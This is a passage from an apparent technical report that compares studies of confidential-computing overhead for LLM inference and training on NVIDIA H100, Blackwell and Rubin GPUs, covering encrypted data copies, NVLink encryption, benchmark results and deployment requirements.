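| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, test by copy size | B200 | Not given | 9.6 GB/s |
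| Asad and Grunseid, separate comparison | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

Asad and Grunseid do not explain why they report both 3.5 GB/s and about 10 GB/s for the same kind of GPU. The higher figure is better supported, because they reached it in two tests and it agrees with Yin and Wang's results. At 10 GB/s, the clinic's 16 GB model takes 1.6 seconds to copy. It would take 4.6 seconds at 3.5 GB/s and about 0.3 seconds on a normal GPU.

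According to Asad and Grunseid, only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, and a core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads made copying slower. Yin and Wang exceeded this limit by running several processes at once, each with its own CUDA context (a working session between software and the GPU). Together, the processes copied data at 34 GB/s on the B300, so the limit seems to apply to each context rather than to the whole GPU.

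A slow start-up can have causes other than slow encryption. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model, although copying that much data at 11.3 GB/s takes under 6 seconds. A loader that spread the work over eight contexts prepared in advance took 8.4 seconds. They call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but both times are from confidential mode, and they give no time with it turned off.

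### Services that keep moving data

Copy speed matters most when several models share one GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this case on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, loading one at a time. Requests arrived in different patterns over 20-minute runs, and the server grouped them into batches before switching models. Normal mode handled 45 to 70 per cent more requests than confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced the number handled by 31 to 41 per cent.

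Once a model was loaded, it processed requests equally fast in confidential and normal modes, so the whole performance loss came from loading. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server finished about 50 per cent of requests in time and the normal one about 70 per cent. With 80 seconds, both finished more than 90 per cent. Even the normal GPU spent less than half its time on inference in these tests, so a service that switches models less often would lose less performance.

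Tan and colleagues studied two cases in which a single model does not fit in the GPU's memory. OPT-66B needs about 132 GB for its weights and the H100 has 80 GB, so the server has to fetch some of the layers from main memory repeatedly. Throughput fell by 82.8 to 88.2 per cent. If copy speed alone determined throughput, the measured copy speeds would predict a loss of 1 − 5.8 / 55.3, or 89.5 per cent, so encryption accounts for nearly all of the loss.

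The smaller OPT-30B fits in the GPU's memory, but under heavy load its KV cache does not. vLLM then pauses some requests, moves their part of the cache to main memory and fetches it back later. When this happened, performance was 33.3 to 52.8 per cent lower in confidential mode. At low request rates the server did not need to move the cache, and the two modes performed about the same.

PipeLLM, a system built by Tan and colleagues, encrypts data while the GPU is busy with other work, rather than making the encryption itself faster. It runs inside the VM, tracks which data the server moves, predicts what the GPU will need next and encrypts that data in advance. The prediction is often easy, because a server that fetches layers from main memory does so in the same order for every token.

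The initialization vector depends on the message count, so data that PipeLLM has encrypted as message 5 won't decrypt if it arrives as message 4. To prevent this, PipeLLM first sends a one-byte dummy message to advance the count. It also blocks the server from writing to data that PipeLLM has already encrypted, so it detects any attempt to change the data and can discard the outdated ciphertext.

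PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6 per cent for models too large for the GPU's memory, and to between 5.2 and 14.2 per cent for OPT-30B. When Tan and colleagues made it predict the wrong order every time, its performance dropped by only 8.3 per cent. PipeLLM uses extra processor threads, and the host can learn from its dummy messages when the server is moving data and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues say the security effect of these new side channels is still unclear.

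An operator can also avoid some of the copying. By default, vLLM moved far more of the KV cache to main memory than it fetched back. When Yin and Wang configured it to move only blocks it had encountered at least twice, the amount moved fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. The time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 ms on a smaller Blackwell card. Direct device access under TDISP could make such workarounds less important.

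### Why the H100 studies disagree

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) published an early and often quoted result in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. On an H100 handling one request at a time, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.8 per cent of its throughput and a model with 14 billion weights lost 4.6 per cent. The time to first token rose by 18 to 19 per cent for both, though for the smaller model the rise was only from 24 to 29 ms.

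Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models have proportionally less overhead. This seems to be because confidential mode added nearly the same time per token to both models, 0.56 ms to the smaller and 0.69 ms to the larger, and the larger model was already slower.

Their most striking result, almost no loss on a 70-billion-weight model, is weak evidence of how a real service would perform. The model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms, and a delay of 0.6 ms would not be noticeable at that speed. The compressed weights take up about 35 GB, which the GPU could read from its memory about a hundred times a second, so the software must have been slowing the model down.

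In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on H100s rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, using a newer version of vLLM. Confidential computing reduced performance by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. Schambach and colleagues saw the same pattern with an 8-billion-weight model on an H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report much larger losses on a Google Cloud machine. They give throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, calculated as a share of confidential-mode throughput. As a share of normal-mode throughput, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. The paper's percentages are still useful for planning because they show how much extra capacity an operator has to buy to make up for the loss.

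They also report that the time to first token rose by 22 to 28 per cent. This increase mostly reflects time that requests spent waiting in a queue. In the Mistral-7B test, a reply took about 35 seconds to generate at 28.5 tokens per second, so it was roughly 1,000 tokens long. The GPU produced 1,459 tokens per second in total, enough for about 1.5 such replies per second, but the test sent it ten requests per second. Even in normal mode, users waited 280 seconds on average for the first token.

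In their second, more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stopped getting faster at 32 requests in confidential mode but kept improving until about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, the typical time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. An operator who tests only at light load could miss this difference. Wang and colleagues did no profiling, so their results don't show what caused the losses.

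| Study | Model and load on the H100 | Baseline | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | TEE mode off, 132 tokens per second | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, compressed, one request at a time | TEE mode off, 2.5 tokens per second | None measurable |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | Similar Azure VM without protection | 4.4 to 7.5% |
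| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | Standard mode, 1,459 tokens per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | Standard mode, 994 tokens per second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, taking turns | Same tests without confidential mode | 31 to 41% |
| Tan and colleagues | OPT-30B, moving KV cache | Confidential computing off | 33.3 to 52.8% |
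| Tan and colleagues | OPT-66B, moving weights | Confidential computing off | 82.8 to 88.2% |

The last three rows measure copying, so they don't contradict the others. The remaining differences depend on how long a step takes and how the server's software behaves. The percentage loss can be larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the computation while the time needed to reach the GPU stays the same. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 per cent on the smaller Blackwell card and 26 per cent on the B300 with the same workload.

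Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala Network. Both companies sell confidential computing. Three of the 2024 study's five authors, including Yin, also gave Phala as their employer. The GPU company io.net helped fund that study, and the server manufacturer Supermicro lent the Blackwell machines. Confidential.ai and Phala gain from a low headline figure, but both also published heavy losses for default settings, which a pure advertisement would have left out. Tan and colleagues work at universities, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues work at a university and IBM. None of the university teams tested the patched B200 set-up, so the figure of less than 1 per cent still needs independent confirmation.

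### Running the model on the processor alone

A service can avoid the link to the GPU by running the whole model on the processor, inside the confidential VM. Chrapek and colleagues tested this on Intel servers whose processors have built-in units for matrix arithmetic. With Llama 2 7B on one processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7 per cent compared with the same machine without virtualization. Part of that loss would occur in any VM. The model still produced each token in less than 200 ms, which is about the speed at which people read.

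Larger models perform worse. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 needs the memory of two CPUs and took more than 200 ms per token. With two CPUs, the performance loss from TDX rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, partly because the hardware encrypts data that passes between them.

A GPU is much faster than a processor but costs much more to rent. For prompts and replies of 128 tokens each, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 costs up to twice as much per million tokens as a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage shrank as batches grew and was gone at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, it disappeared at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of four, a single doubling of the prompt length turned the processor's 86 per cent advantage into a 10 per cent disadvantage. The clinic's letters have 2,000 tokens, so a GPU would probably be cheaper for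 them if enough letters arrive to keep it busy. These prices date from 2025, and Intel contributed money and hardware to the study.

Chrapek and colleagues also consider the processor more secure than the H100, because only the processor encrypts its main memory. The TEE.fail attack has since weakened that argument. Users of a processor-only service don't have to trust GPU firmware, but the model's weights pass over the exposed memory bus for every token.

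### Estimating the overhead of a workload

A reader can make a rough estimate from three numbers: the length of a step in normal mode, the number of steps in a reply, and the amount of data the service copies in bulk for each request. To find the length of a step, divide the batch size by the throughput. The extra time per request is then

X = S × E + B × (1/10 − 1/55)

Here X is in seconds, S is the number of steps, E is the extra time per step in seconds, and B is the bulk data in gigabytes. The copy speeds are 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 55 in normal mode, so each gigabyte adds about 0.08 seconds. If the request takes N seconds in normal mode, the share of throughput lost is X / (N + X).

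The value of E depends on the software, and the studies give these examples:

| Server and GPU | Extra time per step |
|---|---|
| SGLang with patches, B200 | Up to about 0.2 ms |
| SGLang or vLLM with overlap off, B200 or B300 | 0.33 to 0.36 ms |
| vLLM from 2024, one request, H100 | 0.6 to 0.7 ms |
| vLLM with split graphs, 8 requests, B200 | 2.3 ms |
| SGLang without patches, 64 requests, B200 | 2.8 ms |
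| vLLM with overlap on, 128 requests, B300 | 7.5 ms |

Suppose the clinic's service takes 10 ms per step and writes a 300-token summary, so N is 3 seconds. With overlap off, E is about 0.35 ms and X is 0.1 seconds, a loss of 3 per cent. On unpatched SGLang, X is 0.84 seconds, a loss of 22 per cent.

If the server has moved the letter's 250 MiB KV cache to main memory, fetching it back adds only another 0.02 seconds. If the server has to load the 16 GB model before each summary, X rises by 1.3 seconds. In that case, with overlap off, the service loses about 30 per cent of its throughput, almost all of it from copying the weights.

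## Several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine

The clinic's 16 GB model fits on one GPU, but the largest models do not. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a model with a trillion two-byte weights needs at least 11 of them. Operators also split smaller models, because each GPU then has fewer weights to read for every token and more room for the KV cache.

GPUs that split a model between them constantly exchange intermediate results, usually over NVLink, and these results contain information about the prompts. A confidential VM with several GPUs therefore has to protect the links between the GPUs as well as the link from each GPU to the CPU.

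### What the GPUs send each other

Tensor parallelism divides each large weight matrix among the GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the input by its own part of the matrix and gets a partial result. The GPUs then add up their partial results in an all-reduce operation, which leaves every GPU with the full sum. A standard language model needs two all-reduce operations per layer.

An all-reduce handles activations, the numbers that one part of the model passes to the next. Suppose the clinic's provider split its model this way, and the model had 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte activations per token. Each all-reduce would handle 8 KiB per token, and all 64 together would handle 512 KiB. Prefill processes all 2,000 tokens of the letter at once, so its all-reduces would handle about 1 GB. Each new token of the summary would then add 512 KiB.

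Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. The model routes each token to a few of them. The operator puts different experts on different GPUs, so each token's activations go to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results come back. This exchange, called all-to-all, involves many small messages.

Data parallelism gives each GPU a copy of the weights and different requests, so the GPUs exchange almost no data during inference. Large services often combine these methods, for example by copying the attention weights to every GPU and dividing the experts among the GPUs.

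### Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted

In an eight-GPU H100 server, NVLink connects every GPU to four switch chips, called NVSwitches. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker at a switch, or on a link to one, may be able to read or alter the data that the GPUs exchange. NVIDIA avoided the problem in its first software releases by allowing only one GPU per confidential VM.

NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs in the usual way, through bounce buffers, but sends plaintext between GPUs over NVLink. Hopper GPUs could protect the NVLink traffic with their copy engines. The sending GPU would encrypt the data with a key that the two GPUs share and leave the ciphertext in the unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU would fetch it and decrypt it into protected memory. NVIDIA explains in its introduction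 to the mode that going through the copy engines adds delay, so the mode treats NVLink as trusted instead. NVIDIA made the mode generally available with CUDA 12.8.

The unencrypted links expose prompts more than weights. Each GPU normally receives its share of the weights from the VM over PCI Express, so weights cross NVLink only if the software copies them between GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, activations cross NVLink constantly. An attacker who also had the weights could probably recover much of the clinic's letter from these activations, as they could from the KV cache.

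Protected PCIe is designed to keep the host's software away from the links by giving the VM everything connected to them. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), all eight GPUs and all four switches must be assigned to a single VM. The VM can then check the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* verifies that every GPU is in the right mode, the switches are properly configured, and the connections between them match the expected layout.

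Someone with physical access can still tap the links. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data, but adds that equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That difficulty gives some protection against a technician but little against a state. Equipment for tapping memory modules also seemed expensive until Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000.

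According to the release notes, Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. If the initialization vectors for a key run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Operators have to restart the VM to get new keys.

### Blackwell encrypts the links in hardware

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, so it does not need to go through the copy engines. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which one confidential VM has up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links between them.

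Their white paper dates from August 2025, when NVIDIA's release notes still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per VM. A user later reported in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid used version 595 for their tests on eight B200s.

NVIDIA has published little about how the encryption works, and users who asked for documentation in the forum thread got only short answers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a switch ever handles plaintext. Asad and Grunseid's measurements show that one reply was too optimistic in saying that performance will not degrade because the hardware encrypts at or near the full speed of the link.

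### Multicast and direct network transfers

Confidential mode blocks two shortcuts that large services use. One is multicast, in which a GPU sends data once to a switch, which delivers it to several other GPUs. Asad and Grunseid had to adapt an operation that combines an all-reduce with the next calculation, because its usual version depends on multicast.

NVIDIA's release notes list the unsupported functions without giving a reason. Encryption could explain the restriction on multicast, since one ciphertext can't serve several GPUs that have different keys, but Protected PCIe also blocks multicast even though it sends plaintext.

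The other shortcut is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. With confidential mode on, data for another machine has to go from the GPU through a bounce buffer into the VM's memory, over the network, and then through the same stages in reverse. The VM also has to encrypt the data before sending it.

This detour makes it harder to divide a service among machines. Some large services run prefill on one group of machines and generate the replies on another, because the two stages put different demands on the hardware. The KV cache then has to move between machines for every request. At 128 KiB per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has a cache of about 13 GB. Copying it out of one GPU and into another takes 1.3 seconds per copy at the encrypted speed of 10 GB/s, compared with about 0.24 seconds at normal speed. A service could be designed to overlap the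 two copies or spread them over several GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure this kind of serving, which they call a harder integration problem in confidential mode. Without the direct transfers that TDISP may restore, the simplest way to use several machines is to run a complete copy of the model on each, because the copies do not need to communicate.

### How much speed encrypted NVLink loses

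Asad and Grunseid measured transfers between four B200s with confidential mode off and on:

| Transfer between GPUs | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large copies by the copy engines | Not comparable across tests | Not comparable across tests | 10.9 to 12.0% less bandwidth |
| Large copies by the arithmetic cores | Not comparable across tests | Not comparable across tests | 18.0 to 18.3% less bandwidth |
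| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% less bandwidth |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% less bandwidth |
| One small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

The percentages for all-reduce and all-to-all are calculated from the measured speeds. Asad and Grunseid state a 10 per cent loss for both, which does not match their own figures.

The delay for small writes matters most for expert parallelism, where the GPUs exchange many short messages. Sending a command from the VM also took longer with more GPUs, reaching about 31 microseconds with eight.

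### Why short replies lose more

In their main test, Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. They ran it with tensor parallelism over all eight B200s, on a version of SGLang with the patches that remove most of the single-GPU overhead. With 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3 per cent.

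Throughput fell much more for shorter replies. The last column of the table below shows the extra time the server needed per request, calculated by dividing the reply length by the throughput in each mode and taking the difference.

| Reply length | Normal mode, tokens per second | Confidential mode, tokens per second | Throughput lost | Extra server time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
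| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 9 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, medians of five runs | 2,582 to 2,586 | 2,493 to 2,510 | 2.8 to 3.6% | 23 to 30 ms |

The extra time is nearly the same in every row except the single run at 2,048 tokens. Confidential mode seems to add a fixed 25 to 30 ms per request, so the relative overhead shrinks as jobs get longer. The 1.1 per cent figure is probably low by chance. Asad and Grunseid say that single runs vary by about two percentage points, and the medians are more reliable.

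They attribute the overhead to prefill, when all the prompt's tokens go through all-reduce together and the GPUs have to wait for a large amount of encrypted traffic. While generating the reply, the GPUs exchange data for only one token per request at each step, and most of that transfer overlaps with reading the weights from memory. A fixed overhead per request fits this explanation, because each request has one prefill however long its reply is.

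Slower all-reduce alone can hardly explain the loss, though. With 256-token replies, each request took 17 per cent more server time. All-reduce takes 19 per cent longer at the measured speeds, so the GPUs would have to spend about 90 per cent of their time on it to account for that increase. With the 10 per cent loss that Asad and Grunseid state, slower all-reduce could not explain the increase even if it took all the GPUs' time. Slow small writes and the higher overhead of sending commands probably contribute too.

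To support their explanation, Asad and Grunseid note that the GPUs were busier in confidential mode where throughput was lower, and they take this as a sign that the GPUs were encrypting NVLink traffic. But a GPU waiting for data during an all-reduce may also register as busy, so higher utilization doesn't show whether the GPUs were encrypting or waiting.

The loss also depended on the number of simultaneous requests. For 2,048-token replies, it was too small to measure with 1 to 8 requests and levelled off at 5.4 per cent with 64 and 128.

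The clinic's letter-writing workload would perform poorly on a set-up like this because each letter combines a 2,000-token prompt with a 300-token reply. The clinic's provider can avoid the problem by keeping the small model on one GPU.

### Fewer GPUs can be better

The same model on four B200s lost 1.5 per cent, about half as much as on eight. Asad and Grunseid explain that fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce, so less encrypted traffic crosses the links. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500. An operator with eight GPUs would therefore get far more throughput by running two copies of the model on four GPUs each than by spreading one copy over all eight.

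This has little to do with encryption. Even in normal mode, going from four GPUs to eight raised throughput by only about 5 per cent, because the model uses few of its weights for each token. In the four-bit format that Asad and Grunseid used, the model takes up roughly 115 GB and might fit on a single B200, which would remove the NVLink traffic. They did not test this, and it would not be possible with a model that needs eight GPUs.

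### Why long prompts matter only with tensor parallelism

In two further tests, Asad and Grunseid kept the reply at 256 tokens and made the prompt longer. One used MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism for the attention layers. The other used Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, with a copy of the attention weights on each GPU and the experts divided among the eight. The extra server time is calculated as before.

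| Prompt length | With tensor parallelism: throughput lost | Extra time per request | Without tensor parallelism: throughput lost | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 23 ms | 11.1% | 37 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 41 ms | 8.3% | 34 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 47 ms | 2.2% | 15 ms |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 96 ms | 1.9% | 25 ms |

With tensor parallelism, every token of the prompt adds data to the attention layers' all-reduce operations. As prompts get longer, the extra time therefore grows from 23 to 96 ms, faster than the rest of the work. Without tensor parallelism, attention needs no all-reduce, and the extra time shows no upward trend. The normal processing time per request rises from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, so the delay becomes proportionally smaller.

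Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential services with long prompts should prefer data and expert parallelism. The advice is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weaker than they suggest. They write that the two tests differ only in the method of splitting, but the tests also use different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs. Their claim that these methods lose "essentially nothing" is also hard to reconcile with the 11.1 per cent loss at 4,000 tokens.

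A third test doesn't fit the pattern. It showed no loss with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, prompts of 32,000 tokens and replies of 2,048. The longer replies would make prefill a smaller share of the total time, and this test also used SGLang's recommended settings and half as many requests. It was a single run, so an operator with long prompts should test its own workload before relying on the result.

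### Training

Training sends more data between GPUs than inference does, because the GPUs also have to combine the corrections that they calculate for the weights. Asad and Grunseid measured three training set-ups on the eight B200s:

| Model and number format | Normal mode, time per step | Confidential mode, time per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, bf16 (two bytes per number) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
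| 41 billion weights, FP8 (one byte per number) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

These percentages are increases in time. As losses of throughput, they come to about 12, 19 and 10 per cent.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They say FP8 did poorly because it shortens the arithmetic but not the communication, so communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But in their measurements the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even in normal mode, which contradicts this explanation. Their recommendation to train in bf16 holds for this set-up, since bf16 was faster in both modes, but the reason for the 24 per cent remains unclear.

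### NVIDIA's own test

NVIDIA published a test on B300 GPUs in mid-2026 and summarised it as performance "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to that of a system without confidential computing. It used Qwen3.5-397B on a patched version of SGLang, with replies of 1,024 tokens. The detailed results show these losses of throughput:

| Simultaneous requests | Prompts of 1,024 tokens | Prompts of 8,192 tokens |
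|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The 98 per cent figure is close to the best case. The average loss is about 5 per cent with the shorter prompts and 3 per cent with the longer ones, and a busy service with short prompts is likely to lose 5 to 8 per cent.

NVIDIA's results agree well with those of Asad and Grunseid where the two tests overlap. For 32 requests with 1,024 tokens in each direction, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3 per cent, while Asad and Grunseid measured 5.2 per cent in one run and 7.0 per cent in another. The tests used different models and GPUs, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that Asad and Grunseid's figure of 3 per cent applies to long replies rather than to inference in general.

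NVIDIA ran both the normal and confidential tests without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that arranges the GPUs' buffers to allow faster methods for operations such as all-reduce. Some of those methods rely on multicast, which confidential mode blocks. Leaving the option off in both modes is a fair way to isolate the slowdown from encryption. But a customer deciding whether to turn on confidential mode would compare it with the fastest normal set-up, and the slowdown relative to that could be larger, though NVIDIA does not say by how much.

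The results also omit time to first token, although NVIDIA lists it among its measurements. That figure would have been the most useful addition because it includes prefill, where Asad and Grunseid find most of the overhead.

### Whole racks and several machines

Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total, too little for a model with a trillion two-byte weights. Operators can compress the weights to one byte or less each, but those running the largest services also want more GPUs for speed. NVIDIA sells racks in which NVLink connects 72 Blackwell GPUs, but these racks cannot run a confidential VM because their NVIDIA Grace processors do not support confidential computing.

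The next generation is meant to remove that limit. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack. NVIDIA says that the Vera processor supports confidential computing and calls the platform the first rack-scale TEE. VentureBeat reports that the platform encrypts every bus between the processors and GPUs, as well as all NVLink traffic. With 288 GB per GPU, the rack has about 20 TB of GPU memory, enough for a model with several trillion two-byte weights and a large KV cache.

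In January, CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would start offering the rack in the second half of the year, and NVIDIA now describes it as "in full production". The status of its confidential mode is less certain. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Microsoft Azure and others as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but NVIDIA's existing GPUs offer it too, so these companies may not be renting out whole racks in this mode. There appear to be no independent measurements of a confidential rack yet.

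A rack is also harder to attest than a single server. It contains many computers, so one model would presumably run in several confidential VMs. Each VM would have to check the others, their GPUs and the switches before sharing keys with them. If the check missed a computer the operator had tampered with, that computer would receive its part of the weights and activations in plaintext.

Traffic that leaves the rack crosses an ordinary network. According to Tech Edition, NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic on Vera Rubin racks at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, about ten times the speed of encrypted copies between a VM and a B200. For the clinic or a model's owner, the protection depends on who controls the keys. DOCA runs on network processors that normally belong to the operator's infrastructure. If the operator manages the keys, the encryption protects against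 someone who taps a cable but not against the operator. Customers who want protection from the operator need keys that only the attested VMs or GPUs can obtain. Today that means encrypting the traffic in the VM and sending it through bounce buffers, which is slower.

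## Hardware, firmware and software a deployment needs

A confidential inference service needs a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, a GPU with a confidential mode, matching GPU firmware and driver, suitable kernels on the host and in the VM, and access to the services that verify attestation. These parts must be compatible with one another. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that a configuration tested on one GPU generation, driver or firmware version doesn't automatically cover another.

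### What fails when a part is missing

| Part | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| TDX or SEV-SNP, switched on in the server's firmware settings | The host can start only an ordinary VM, which can't produce a valid quote |
| GPU in confidential mode | The GPU works normally, but the host can read its memory |
| Matching GPU firmware and driver | The driver may not start, or the verifier finds no reference values that fit |
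| Host kernel and hypervisor with support for confidential VMs | The host can't create the VM |
| Guest kernel with the same support | The VM can't start, or can't run the GPU's driver |
| Verification services | The key service can't complete its checks and should withhold the key |

The GPU's mode is the most dangerous item to get wrong, because the service still works and only attestation reveals the problem. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, a GPU in DevTools mode starts in the ready state, before anyone has checked it. An operator who checks only the ready state would therefore not notice that the GPU is in DevTools mode.

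Operators should test that a deployment refuses what it should, as well as that it works. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for Kubernetes lists cases that must end in a refusal, including an altered VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data and an administrator who tries to run a command inside the container.

Kernel support has become easier to get. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes specified a special Intel version of kernel 6.12 for TDX hosts. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its confidential containers, now specifies Ubuntu 25.10 with its default kernel, 6.17 or later, for both Intel and AMD processors. The listed generations are AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids.

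Model numbers are a more reliable guide for buyers than these code names. A second NVIDIA document titled *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, this one for confidential VMs, describes a Dell server with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and labels them Genoa. AMD's numbering puts the 9555 in the next generation, Turin, which the list of supported platforms doesn't name.

The NVIDIA driver should be installed inside the VM, not on the host. Administrators therefore can't use NVIDIA's usual monitoring tool on the host and have to get the GPU's driver version and status from the VM.

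### Two servers tested in 2026

Two of the performance studies published their software versions, which gives a buyer a starting point:

| Part | B200 server, Asad and Grunseid | B300 server, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Two Intel Xeon 6767P | Intel with TDX, model not listed |
| TDX module | 2.0.14 | Not listed |
| Operating system and kernel | Ubuntu 24.04.3, kernel 7.0.9 | Host: Ubuntu 25.10, kernel 6.17.0-20. Guest: Ubuntu 24.04.4, kernel 6.8.0-124 |
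| Hypervisor software and VM firmware | QEMU 11.0.0, OVMF 2025.02 | Not listed |
| GPU firmware | Not listed | 1.4.x |
| GPU driver | 595.71.05 | 595.71.05 |
| CUDA | Not listed | 13.2 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts the transfers | Version not listed | 3.6.0 |
| Inference server | SGLang 0.5.13.post1 and a patched branch; vLLM 0.21.0 and 0.22.0 | SGLang 0.5.12 with patches to SGLang and FlashInfer |

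Both teams ran eight-GPU confidential VMs or servers of that class with the same driver version, so that version is the most useful detail. Neither list is enough to rebuild the machine, because Asad and Grunseid leave out the GPU's firmware, and NVIDIA leaves out the TDX module, the hypervisor and the VM's firmware. Attestation measures most of these components, so a customer who wants to approve such a server also needs the missing versions.

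NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists the items needed for a full deployment record, including those in the table as well as network cards, disk layout, certificates, the command that launches the VM and the procedure for capturing its measurements. It also assigns an owner to each group of items. For example, the server's manufacturer and the operator are responsible for the firmware, and the model provider shares responsibility for the VM image.

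### Which accelerators have a confidential mode

The position for NVIDIA's products in late 2026 is as follows:

| Accelerator | Confidential mode | GPUs per VM | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Yes | One, or all eight in a server with NVLink unencrypted | General release |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Yes | One, or up to eight with encrypted NVLink | General release |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Yes | Up to eight with encrypted NVLink | NVIDIA published tests in mid-2026; support in its container software follows in version 1.1.0 |
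| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | One | Supported by NVIDIA; in preview at Google Cloud in June 2026 |
| GB10 (DGX Spark desktop computer) | No | None | Not offered |
| Rubin, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Number per VM not stated; one security domain covers 72 GPUs | NVIDIA describes the rack as in production, but no independent test of its confidential mode has appeared |

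The entry on version 1.1.0 comes from a draft of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software, so the date and details could change.

Unlike the larger GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the processor's package, where a technician could reach the connections. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the card encrypts traffic to these chips. The faster, more expensive B200 keeps plaintext in its memory and relies on the package being hard to open. The RTX PRO 6000 may therefore offer better protection against a probe on GPU memory, although the release notes don't specify whether its encryption also detects tampering.

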